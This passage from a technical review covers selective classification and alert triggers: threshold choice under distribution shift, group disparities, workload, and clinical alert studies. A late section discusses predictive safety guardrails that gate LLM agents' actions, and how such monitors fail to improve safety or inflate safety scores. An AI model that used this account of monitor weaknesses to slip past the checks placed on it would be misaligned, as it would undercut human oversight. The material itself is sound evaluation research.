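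The second row includes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. This case is the easiest to handle mathematically, and most repairs assume it. New classes can raise the selective error noticeably even when they are rare. If the selective error was 1% and one in every hundred accepted images now shows an unknown species, the error rises to about 2%. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, call the appearance of new classes label shift, a term that many other papers use for a changed base rate.

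Manipulation is the hardest case because the new data depend on the rule. An attacker who can query the system may search for inputs that get wrong predictions with low uncertainty scores, even if such inputs were rare in the calibration data.

### Tuning a threshold for an unknown threat

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much it matters whether the designer choosing a threshold knows how the data will change. They trained two network designs on each of three sets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN) and gave each of the six networks four monitors, for 24 in total. Each monitor computes an uncertainty score and rejects predictions that score above a threshold. Two of the four use the network's outputs, and the other two compare its internal features with those of the training images.

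Each monitor faced nine threats, one at a time. Three were sets of images from new classes, three were changes to the image (brightness, blur and pixelation), and three were standard attacks that make small changes to an image to cause an error. For each threat, Dang and colleagues chose the threshold on four different sets:

- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and the target threat, meaning the one in the test;
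- ordinary images and the eight other threats;
- ordinary images and all nine threats.

The test always combined new ordinary images with new examples of the target threat. Crossing 24 monitors, nine threats and four sets gave 864 experiments. A monitor succeeded if it rejected wrong predictions and accepted correct ones, whether or not the image was unusual.

Dang and colleagues first chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, counting errors as positives. In 116 of the 864 runs (13%), this threshold was so low that the monitor rejected every test input. They attribute this to class imbalance. Ordinary images produce few errors, but the sets with many threats consist largely of errors, because every image from a new class counts as an error and the attacks are designed to cause errors.

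A small calculation shows why this misleads F1. Compare a useful rule, which rejects 80% of errors and 20% of correct predictions, with a rule that rejects everything:

| Share of errors in the threshold set | F1 of the useful rule | F1 of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Rejecting everything gives perfect recall and a precision equal to the share of errors. When errors make up 80% of the set, that precision is already 80%, so the useful rule can raise it by at most 20 percentage points, which is too little to make up for the errors it misses.

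The first remedy, over-sampling, repeats examples of the rarer kind to bring the ratio of errors to correct predictions to between 0.4 and 0.6, and then maximizes F1 as before. The second replaces F1 with the g-mean:

**g-mean = √(recall × share of correct predictions accepted)**

A rule that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero, and the useful rule has 0.80 in all three rows of the table.

Both remedies helped. F1 with over-sampling caught more errors, while the g-mean rejected fewer correct predictions. Over-sampling clearly improved on plain F1 when the threshold set included the other threats, but it lowered the F1 score on the test set when the threshold set contained only ordinary images and the target threat. Setting the threshold by g-mean also gave higher F1 scores, g-means and recall than the common rule of thumb of accepting 95% of correct predictions.

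Knowing the threat in advance gave the best results under both remedies. Adding the eight other threats to the target threat made the threshold worse, and once those eight were included, adding or omitting the target made no significant difference. When the threat was unknown, using only ordinary images and maximizing the g-mean worked best. This gave better g-means on the test sets than adding the other threats and maximizing F1 with over-sampling (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), and the F1 scores were similar (p = 0.2).

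Dang and colleagues illustrate the differences with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, under an attack called FGSM. The monitor's AUROC was 0.85 throughout, because only the threshold changed. The rates they report imply that 25% of the test predictions were wrong, which makes it possible to calculate the selective error for each threshold:

| Threshold set | Measure | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected | Selective error |
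|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | F1 with over-sampling | 97% | 45% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary images | g-mean | 91% | 32% | 4.3% |
| With target threat | F1 with over-sampling | 91% | 32% | 4.3% |
| With target threat | g-mean | 88% | 29% | 5.4% |
| With other threats | F1 with over-sampling | 94% | 35% | 3.2% |
| With other threats | g-mean | 61% | 16% | 13.4% |

The same score gave a selective error of 1.7% to 13.4%. This is an extreme case, because Dang and colleagues picked the example with the largest differences among monitors with a good AUROC. Their general results are ranks and p-values, so they show which option wins more often but not by how much. They also calculated the p-values as if 216 comparisons were independent, although these comparisons share three image sets and six networks.

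None of these thresholds had a guaranteed error rate. The F1 score and the g-mean balance missed errors against needless rejections, so a threshold that maximizes either one may allow more errors than the target rate, even on perfectly matched data. The attacks targeted only the classifier, and an attacker who also tried to lower the uncertainty score would be harder to stop.

### When a stricter threshold makes things worse

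Tightening the threshold as a precaution against a suspected change in the data can raise selective error. Liang and colleagues took an ImageNet classifier with 88.8% accuracy and tested it on a mixture of ordinary images and images from classes it had never learned. With most uncertainty scores, selective error did not keep falling as coverage fell, and it rose sharply near zero coverage, almost to the error rate of accepting every image.

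That is a high rate. If the mixture contained all 50,000 ordinary images and all 17,256 new-class images in the collection, about 34% of the predictions would be wrong with no abstention. A very strict threshold would then give an error rate not far below that, because some of the classifier's most confident predictions were on images from classes it didn't know.

Three scores avoided the problem. One measures the distance to the nearest training examples, but Liang and colleagues caution that it is sensitive to its settings. The other two are margin scores, which they propose for this purpose. The simpler one is the difference between the two largest raw outputs, before the softmax. Multiplying all the raw outputs by a positive constant can change how softmax scores rank inputs, as temperature scaling did in the earlier example, but it never changes the ranking by margin. Liang and colleagues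 also expect an image from an unknown class to have a small margin, because no raw output will be much larger than the others.

In a simulation with four overlapping classes, the two margin scores performed identically. After small random changes to the inputs, they still ranked predictions better than the softmax scores did, but after large changes they lost this advantage at high coverage. Liang and colleagues consider this loss less worrying because nobody should deploy a classifier that performs so badly, but an operator may not know that the inputs have changed so much.

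Their results concern only ranking. They draw the risk-coverage curves directly from the test data and leave choosing a threshold to future work. A better ranking makes it more likely that some threshold would meet the target after the data change, but finding that threshold still takes labelled examples from the new population.

### How much of the shortfall is due to shift?

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a real selective classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. The gap is the difference between their accuracies at a given coverage. In the running example, the classifier is right on 90% of inputs, so an ideal ranking would make no errors at 80% coverage. The actual rule is right on 98% of accepted predictions, so the gap is 2 percentage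 points.

They propose an upper bound on the gap with five terms:

1. noise in the labels that no classifier could predict;
2. the limits of the model;
3. mistakes in the ranking;
4. sampling error;
5. a remainder, mainly for imperfect training and distribution shift.

The part of the remainder due to shift is at most the distance between the training and test populations. This distance is the largest difference, over a family of functions, between a function's average in one population and its average in the other.

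The experiments show the effect of shift but don't express it as a percentage of the gap. They used artificial data that had been sheared, rotated and moved, CIFAR-10 images corrupted with increasing severity, and a cancer detector tested on tissue images from a different hospital. As the shift became more severe, the gap widened and more errors remained among the confident predictions, so abstaining no longer separated the easy inputs from the hard ones.

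The bound can't show what percentage of the gap each cause accounts for, because its terms are upper limits and can add up to more than the gap. As printed, they can also add up to less. Suppose the true label is class 1 for a random 10% of inputs, and the classifier always predicts class 1. At 10% coverage, an ideal ranking would select only correct predictions, while the real classifier is right 10% of the time, so the gap is 90 points. Apart from sampling error, the paper's terms add up to only 10 points, because its formula for the limits of the model gives zero whenever the prediction is class 1. The terms are therefore more useful for finding possible causes than for dividing the gap among them.

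### Weighting the calibration data

Under covariate shift, old labels can still provide an estimate of the new error rate. Each calibration example gets a weight w(x), which is how common its input is in use divided by how common it was at calibration. Then:

**estimated selective error = total weight of accepted errors / total weight of accepted examples**

Suppose a camera system accepts 900 daytime calibration images and gets 9 wrong, and accepts 100 night-time images and gets 5 wrong. The selective error is 1.4%. In winter, half of the accepted images are taken at night, so each night-time calibration image needs nine times the weight of a daytime one. The estimated selective error becomes (9 + 9 × 5) / (900 + 9 × 100) = 3%.

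The new estimate is also much less certain, because most of it comes from 5 errors in 100 images. At δ = 0.05, the upper bound for the original mix was 2.2%. Combining separate binomial bounds for day and night, each at δ/2, gives an upper bound of 6.6% for the winter mix. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the common compromise of raising the weights to a power below 1. With a power of one half, a night-time image would have three times the weight of a daytime one. The estimate would vary less from sample to sample, but here it would be 2%, which is too low.

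The formal guarantees rest on different assumptions about the weights. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) assumes the weights are known exactly, and its guarantee for sets of possible labels holds on average over calibration sets and inputs. If the weights are estimated, a finite-sample guarantee also has to account for errors in them. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) requires the weights to have an upper bound and notes that large weights may require more calibration data. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses the weights in a procedure that selects predictions from a batch.

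Two other methods relax the assumptions in different ways. *KMM-CP* (2026) estimates the weights from unlabelled inputs and limits its guarantee to regions where the estimates are reliable. No weighting could make up for a calibration set without night-time images, for instance. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) does not require the label probabilities for each input to stay the same, but its certificate includes an allowance for any change in them. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) makes no claim under shift and uses ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs, only as a stress test.

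In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that either certifies that the rule both meets the target error rate and answers a minimum share of the new inputs, or refuses to certify anything. The minimum share stops a rule from meeting the target by abstaining on almost everything. They prove that knowing only an upper limit on the weights is not enough, because no procedure could certify both requirements for every shift within that limit, however much data it had. Their practical version therefore assumes that the inputs fall into groups fixed in advance, and that the shift changes only the sizes of those groups.

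In a simulation with 1,024 settings, the procedure issued a certificate in 583 settings when it had the exact weights, but in only 8 when it estimated them. None of the certified rules violated either guarantee. A plug-in version, which treats estimates as exact, had statistically significant violations in 662 settings. Liu and colleagues also calibrated a question-answering system on SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia articles, and tried to certify it for questions about news, but the procedure did not issue a certificate.

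The simulations also suggest that only the weights of accepted inputs matter much. In one family of settings, the spread of those weights had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of labelled examples the procedure needed, while the spread of weights over all inputs had a correlation of 0.03. This is expected, because even a very large weight on an input that the rule rejects has no effect on selective error.

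### A threshold that adapts

If labels for accepted predictions arrive quickly, an adaptive threshold can work without any weights. After each label, the system replaces τ with

**τ + γ(α − z)**

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, α is the target, and γ is a small step. Errors tighten the threshold, and correct predictions loosen it slightly. Suppose the uncertainty scores run from 0 to 1. Once τ falls below 0, the rule accepts nothing more. Adding up the steps shows that among N accepted predictions, whatever the inputs, there can be at most

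**αN + (starting τ)/γ + 1 errors**

With a target error rate of 1%, a starting threshold of 0.5 and a step of 0.01, there are at most 151 errors in the first 10,000 accepted predictions, or 1.5%. This limit holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

However, the guarantee covers only the long run. The first 50 accepted predictions could all be wrong, which may be unacceptable for a machine that can injure someone. The system may also reach a threshold below 0 and abstain from then on. It also needs a label for every accepted prediction, and an abstaining system doesn't normally collect these. Without labels, the operator can still watch for changes in coverage. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) turns this into a formal test, but the test doesn't measure the new error rate.

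### An average over two groups

Even if nothing changes, a guarantee on the average doesn't protect each group, as noted earlier. Suppose the 1,000 inputs in the running example come from two groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong with no abstention | 50 (6.3%) | 50 (25%) | 100 (10%) |
| Accepted | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong among accepted | 8 (1.1%) | 8 (8%) | 16 (2%) |

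The overall selective error is 2%, but in group B it is 8%. Abstention lowered the error rate in both groups and cut the difference between them from 19 percentage points to 7. However, the ratio of group B's error rate to group A's rose from four to seven. Group B also gets an automatic answer only half the time, compared with 88% for group A.

Because the groups' error rates differ, a change in the mix of groups can push the overall error above the target. If group B grew to half of the accepted predictions and each group's error rate stayed the same, the overall selective error would rise to 4.6%.

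### How abstention can widen the gap

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five data sets in which models tend to rely on misleading cues. One contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for medical devices instead of fluid. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no device, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

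Overall accuracy improved with abstention on all five sets, but the results for the worst group varied. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On three other sets, including the X-rays, it rose at some levels of abstention and fell at others. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell to half. The second-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two widened from 12 points to 20.

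Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which here means the model's confidence with a plus sign if the prediction is correct and a minus sign if it is wrong. Abstention removes the predictions with margins near zero, and what remains depends on how many confident errors the group has. For example, suppose that margins in each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the rule abstains when the margin is between −1 and 1:

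| Average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy among accepted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| −0.3 | 38% | 29% | 34% |

For a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal, accuracy provably rises steadily with abstention if it starts at 50% or more, and falls steadily if it starts below 50%. This matches the result on CelebA, where accuracy in the worst group started below 50% and fell with abstention.

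A group can also be at a disadvantage even when its accuracy improves. Jones and colleagues compare each rule with a reference that accepts the same total numbers of correct and wrong predictions but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the two-group example, the reference would accept about 131 correct and 8 wrong predictions from group B, an error rate of 5.8%. The actual rule's error rate for group B is 8%, because it accepts fewer of the group's correct predictions than the reference would. On the five data sets, real rules did substantially worse than the reference for the worst group.

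Training with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst, can reduce the problem. It made the groups' accuracy much more similar before any abstention. Abstention then consistently improved accuracy in the worst group, although small gaps remained on two data sets. The method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

### A threshold for each group

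A designer can also certify a separate threshold for each group. If every group's selective error is at most 2%, the overall selective error is too, whatever the mix of groups. This protects against changes in the mix without any weights, but not against changes within a group.

The main drawback is that each group needs enough accepted calibration examples of its own. With a single threshold, certifying an error rate of at most 2% at δ = 0.05 takes at least 149 accepted examples with no errors. Certifying two groups together requires splitting δ between them, which raises the minimum to 183 per group. Group B's 100 accepted examples would be too few even if all of them were correct.

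To meet the target, group B will also need a stricter threshold, which reduces its coverage. Suppose the new threshold accepts 30% of group B's inputs. Getting 183 accepted examples then takes 610 labelled examples from group B, or about 3,050 from the whole population. With ten groups, the minimum is 263 accepted examples per group. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population and has the same 30% coverage, random sampling would require about 88,000 labelled examples. Sampling that group separately would require about 880, which is valid because each certificate applies only to its own group.

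The system must also know each input's group when it makes the prediction. It can easily tell day from night, but information about a person's sex or race may be missing, or the law may restrict its use. Jones and colleagues study models that don't receive this information when they make predictions.

Setting a separate threshold for each group doesn't improve the ranking within a group. If a model is more often wrong when it is more confident, as happened for the worst group on CelebA, the only threshold that meets a strict error target may reject the whole group. Equal error rates would then come with very unequal access to automatic decisions, and possibly longer waits for a human one. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could even use uncertainty as a pretext for deferring people it doesn't want to serve. Reports therefore need to include both coverage and selective error for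 each group.

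## How often do triggers fire in use, and what do they catch?

Someone has to deal with every trigger, and counting the justified ones in two ways shows how much work that is. In the alarm view, where the positive case is the error or harmful event, justified triggers as a share of all cases equal the trigger rate times precision. They also equal the base rate times recall, since they are the positive cases that the rule catches. Setting the two products equal gives the workload equation:

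**trigger rate = base rate × recall / precision**

With a base rate of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a precision of 10%, a trigger fires on 0.9% of cases. In a million cases, it raises 9,000 alarms, of which 900 are correct, and misses 100 positive cases. At five minutes per alarm, the review takes 750 hours, or 50 minutes for each positive case caught.

Review capacity limits both recall and precision. In the same million cases, a team that can review only 500 alarms can't catch more than half of the 1,000 positives, even if every alarm is correct. A team that reviews 20,000 alarms can't have a precision above 5%, because at most 1,000 of those alarms can be correct.

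The population determines the base rate. Choosing a threshold can fix one of the other three quantities, and the detector's quality then determines the remaining two. Studies of real triggers differ in which quantity they fix, so the same quantity can be a design choice in one study and a result in another.

### A second look at mammograms

In the German breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to call her back for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to read scans with software called Vara MG. The software gives each scan a score. If the score is above a threshold but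 the radiologist has called the scan unsuspicious, a feature called the safety net marks the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

PRAIM fixed the trigger rate. The threshold came from older scans, on which it gave an average trigger rate of 1.5%, and the rate in the study was also 1.5%. The table follows the scans that at least one radiologist read with the software:

| Stage | Scans | Share of previous stage |
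|---|---|---|
| Read with the software | 260,739 | |
| Score above the threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Prompt shown | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman called back | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer found | 204 | 38% |

About one prompt in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and these diagnoses made up 12% of the 1,679 cancers found in this group. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net scans and 30 seconds for scans the software left unclassified. If each prompt added the 69-second difference, the prompts added about 43 hours of reading in total, or 13 minutes per cancer diagnosed after a prompt, not counting the consensus conferences and further tests.

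The true precision of the prompts may be higher than one in 11, because radiologists rejected 1,156 of them and the study does not yet have follow-up data on those women. If 2% of those women had cancer, the radiologists rejected about 23 correct prompts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate this after two to three years of follow-up.

They write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but that may not be true of all of them. For more than half of the scans, only one of the two radiologists used the software, and the other could have sent some of the same women to the consensus conference. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe a design that makes the added benefit easier to count. The software acts as an extra reader in addition to the usual two and flags cases for further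 review.

After statistical adjustment, PRAIM also found that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back about the same share of women in both groups. But women weren't randomly assigned. Some radiologists used the software for scans it had tagged as normal and then switched to another program for the rest, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment. At least one author is affiliated with the software's vendor.

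Every cancer found counts as a full success when precision is calculated, but finding one doesn't always prevent harm. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become invasive, and treating it may bring no benefit.

A trigger rate set on older scans doesn't always hold on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 sites, where its output did not affect care. The data had shifted, and the threshold needed resetting.

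### Kidney-injury alerts at a fixed ratio

Tomašev and colleagues fixed precision instead. In 2019, they published a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead, trained on records of more than 700,000 people from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. According to *Emerging early diagnostic methods for acute kidney injury*, they evaluated it at a precision of one third, or two false alerts for every true one. At that precision, it predicted 55.8% of the injuries and would have raised an alert for fewer than 3% of inpatients each day.

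The recall therefore resulted from choosing a two-to-one ratio. The evaluation used past records, so it could not show whether doctors would act on the alerts or whether patients would benefit. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a later review, notes that 93.6% of the patients were men and that models trained on these data did worse for women. The 55.8% recall is therefore a poor guide for a hospital where half the patients are women.

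A stricter test is to run a model in silent mode, where it scores current patients but staff don't see the alerts. *Developing an Agnostic Risk Prediction Model for Early AKI Detection* reports a three-month silent run on cancer patients. The model predicted 61.2% of kidney injuries, with just under 1.5 false alerts for every true one.

Both figures look better than those of Tomašev and colleagues, but an alert could count as correct more easily in the silent run. It was correct if an injury followed within 30 days, whereas the earlier model had a window of 48 hours. The results also depend on whether one counts patients or injuries. Of the 447 patients with a kidney injury, 73.8% had an alert before at least one of their injuries, but the model predicted only 61.2% of all the injuries.

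### Sepsis alerts at a fixed recall

Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Studies of the first version gave it a poor reputation. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites an earlier finding that the first version had a recall of 33% and a precision of 12% at standard thresholds. The second version, released in 2022, scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

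Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They fixed recall, choosing the threshold at each system that caught 60% of sepsis cases before onset. The trigger rates in the table come from the workload equation, and the other figures are theirs:

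| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Trigger rate, as a share of visits | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

The systems needed very different thresholds to reach the same recall, even though each had tuned the model on its own past patients. With Emory's threshold, recall in Michigan would have been below 60%.

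Precision alone is a poor guide to workload here. Oregon and Emory have almost the same precision, but Oregon's alert fires on nearly twice as large a share of visits because sepsis is nearly twice as common there. MetroHealth has the best ranking of the four but lower precision than Oregon because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth.

The 60% recall also leaves out some sepsis cases. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers recall there from 60% to about 42%. At the other three systems, recall falls to between 48% and 54%.

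A warning just before onset counts as a catch but may be of little use. Among the cases the model caught, the median warning time ranged from 1.9 hours at Emory to 10.3 hours in Oregon. The median lead over the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, was 1.4 to 7.1 hours. The study did not measure whether patients did better as a result.

### Counting patients or predictions

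These precision figures count each visit once, however many times the alert fires. Because staff may have to deal with each alert separately, Wong and colleagues also counted individual scores above the threshold and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. Measured this way, precision was only 3% to 5%, and staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two ways of counting in more detail. They ran the same model in silent mode at three Boston-area hospitals, without tuning it to local patients. They fixed the threshold at 25, the score Epic recommends for a first evaluation, and measured the resulting performance. The data covered 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis.

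| | Per stay | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Precision | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

For stays with sepsis, the first method uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset. For stays without sepsis, it uses the highest score from the whole stay. Every hour, the second method takes each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checks whether sepsis follows within the next eight hours.

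Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method is too optimistic. It discards false alerts raised more than eight hours before a patient develops sepsis, and it counts repeated false alerts in one stay as a single mistake. Patients without sepsis also tend to have short stays, which give the model fewer chances to raise a false alert. But counting every prediction also depends on choices such as the eight-hour window. An alert nine hours before onset counts as false, although a doctor might have found it useful.

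The right count for planning staff time depends on which alerts require work. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list and later ones need no action, the per-stay figures apply. If a nurse has to respond every time, the per-prediction figures are closer to the actual workload. The four rates in the workload equation must also use the same unit, because combining a base rate per stay with a precision per prediction gives a meaningless trigger rate.

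An average trigger rate also doesn't show when triggers fire most often. In the Boston data, 13.6% of predictions exceeded the threshold in the first two hours after admission, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later, so most of the work would fall on the staff who admit patients.

### Alarm fatigue

People who see many false alarms may start to dismiss all alarms quickly, including the real ones. This effect, alarm fatigue, means that a looser threshold can catch fewer cases even though it has a higher recall. In a million cases with 1,000 positives, let a strict rule have a recall of 70% and a precision of 30%, and a loose rule 90% and 10%:

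| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 2,333 | 9,000 |
| Positives flagged | 700 | 900 |
| Share of these that reviewers act on | 95% | 70% |
| Positives caught in the end | 665 | 630 |

The shares of alarms that reviewers act on are made up, but they illustrate what to measure. The loose rule is better only if reviewers still act on at least 74% of its justified alarms.

The hospital studies give little direct evidence on this. Tuttle and colleagues consider 24 false alerts per true one probably unsustainable, but their model ran without showing alerts to staff, so the study couldn't test whether staff would tire of them. *The rate of acute kidney injury (AKI) alert detection* found that patients' outcomes were associated with the share of kidney alerts that their doctors saw. This association in past records can't show that seeing the alerts affected outcomes, because wards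 where doctors check alerts more often may also give better care in other ways.

In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 48% of the prompts, although only 9% led to a cancer diagnosis. One likely reason they didn't dismiss every prompt, despite the low precision, is that prompts were rare, at about one per 117 scans. A prompt also appeared only when the radiologist and the software disagreed, so it never repeated something the radiologist had already noticed.

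Many hospitals reduce the number of alerts by muting them for some hours after one fires. Wong and colleagues recommend such strategies. In their simulation, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, although precision stayed low. But Tuttle and colleagues found that with the same muting period, AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that patients who develop sepsis often have an early false alert, which mutes the alerts closer to onset.

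That result probably overstates the harm, because the calculation counts a muted alert as a complete loss even if the early alert leads a nurse to watch the patient more closely. But if the nurse dismisses the early alert, muting removes the second warning. A compromise, which would need its own test, is to let a muted alert fire again if the score rises well above its earlier level.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

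Evaluations often assume that every case sent to a person gets the right answer. Kivlichan and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure with this assumption for comment moderation, where software classifies comments and passes the uncertain ones to human moderators. As Traub and colleagues describe it, the measure fixes the share of cases under review, sets the error on those cases to zero, and then calculates AUROC or average precision for the combined system of software and moderators.

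Later studies have used this measure with moderators reviewing 0.5% of cases. If the software is wrong on 10% of cases, even perfect moderators can correct at most one error in 20.

The assumption of perfect reviewers can also lead to the wrong threshold. The classifier in the running example makes 100 errors in 1,000 predictions and has four possible thresholds. The table shows how many errors remain after review, depending on how often the reviewers themselves are wrong:

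| Triggers | Model errors accepted | Errors left, perfect reviewers | Reviewers wrong 5% of the time | Reviewers wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 60 | 62.5 | 65 |
| 100 | 36 | 36 | 41 | 46 |
| 200 | 16 | 16 | 26 | 36 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 44 |

A case is worth sending to a person only if the model is more likely to be wrong about it than the person is. More review is always better when reviewers are perfect, but when they are wrong 10% of the time, 200 triggers are better than 400. The extra 200 cases contain only 12 model errors, and the reviewers would make about 20 errors of their own. Triggers also tend to select hard cases, on which people may do worse than their average.

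Reviewers can also rely too much on the software. In PRAIM, the software tagged more than half of the scans as normal. Among these scans, radiologists reading without the software found 25 cancers in 107,164 scans (2.3 per 10,000), while those reading with it found 20 in 154,891 (1.3 per 10,000). The tag may have made radiologists less attentive, but the evidence is weak because a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time and the radiologists chose which scans to read with the software.

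### Guardrails that predict an agent's next steps

Some triggers pass the case to another program instead of a person. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested triggers for AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps. A predictor (another call to a language model) forecast the consequences of an action before the agent took it. In one setting, the agent could choose whether to consult the predictor. In the other, a gate blocked any action the predictor flagged as too risky, and the agent had to propose a new one.

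They fixed how much control the predictor had and measured safety, task completion and computing cost. The main results don't include how often the gate blocked an action or how many of those blocks were justified, so the workload equation can't be applied to them. The table shows the effect of the gate on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-style computer tasks. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Safety, no predictor | Safety, gate | Completion, no predictor | Completion, gate |
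|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate made all four agents safer, but two of them completed clearly less work. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as running without a predictor. Results were worse on simulated household tasks, where the share of tasks that were completed and passed every safety check rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents.

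When agents could choose whether to consult the predictor, they did so in 25% to 47% of the office tasks and at most 16% of the household tasks. In the office tasks, they changed their planned action after about 90% of consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe actions was only 0% to 20%. A trigger can therefore change agents' behaviour often without making it much safer.

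One of their experiments shows why a safety score should be reported alongside task completion. They reversed the predictor's verdicts, so that the gate blocked actions it should have allowed and vice versa. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the working gate, while task completion fell to 13.7. The reversed gate probably blocked most ordinary actions, which left the agent few chances to break rules. Selective prediction has the same problem, since a classifier that always abstains makes no errors.

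In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the verdicts but replaced the explanations with irrelevant text. The safety score rose by 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. They take this as a sign that agents don't use the predictions properly. However, the gate still had the original verdicts and could block the same kinds of action, so there was no strong reason to expect safety to fall. The drop in completion suggests that the explanations helped the agents find an acceptable way to finish the task.

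The predictors were also tested on recorded tasks in which every step had a risk label. For several models, recall fell sharply when the risky step came later than the current one, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. If 5% of steps are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time, so high accuracy can hide many missed risks. A monitor meant to give early warning therefore needs a separate recall figure for each number of steps ahead.

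### Recall when nobody checks the rest

That test could measure recall because every step had a label. In use, people usually review only the triggers, which is enough to estimate precision but not recall.

Even a study that seems to label everyone can have this problem. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires an order for a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated don't count as cases. If an alert makes doctors more likely to order the tests and drugs, the patient also becomes more likely to be labeled with sepsis. Both effects make recall look better than it is. But Wong and colleagues point out that the share of patients with a sepsis label didn't change noticeably when the new model replaced the old one.

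The random audit of unflagged cases that supplies labels for a breach alarm can also provide an estimate of recall. Let C be the number of positives the trigger caught and N the number of unflagged cases. If an audit of m unflagged cases finds k positives, then:

**estimated recall = C / (C + N × k / m)**

In the example of a million cases, the trigger catches 900 positives and misses 100 among the 991,000 unflagged cases. An audit of 1,000 unflagged cases would find no positives about 90% of the time, giving an estimated recall of 100%. But at δ = 0.05, finding none shows only that fewer than 0.3% of the unflagged cases are positive. That allows for almost 3,000 missed cases, so recall could be as low as 23%.

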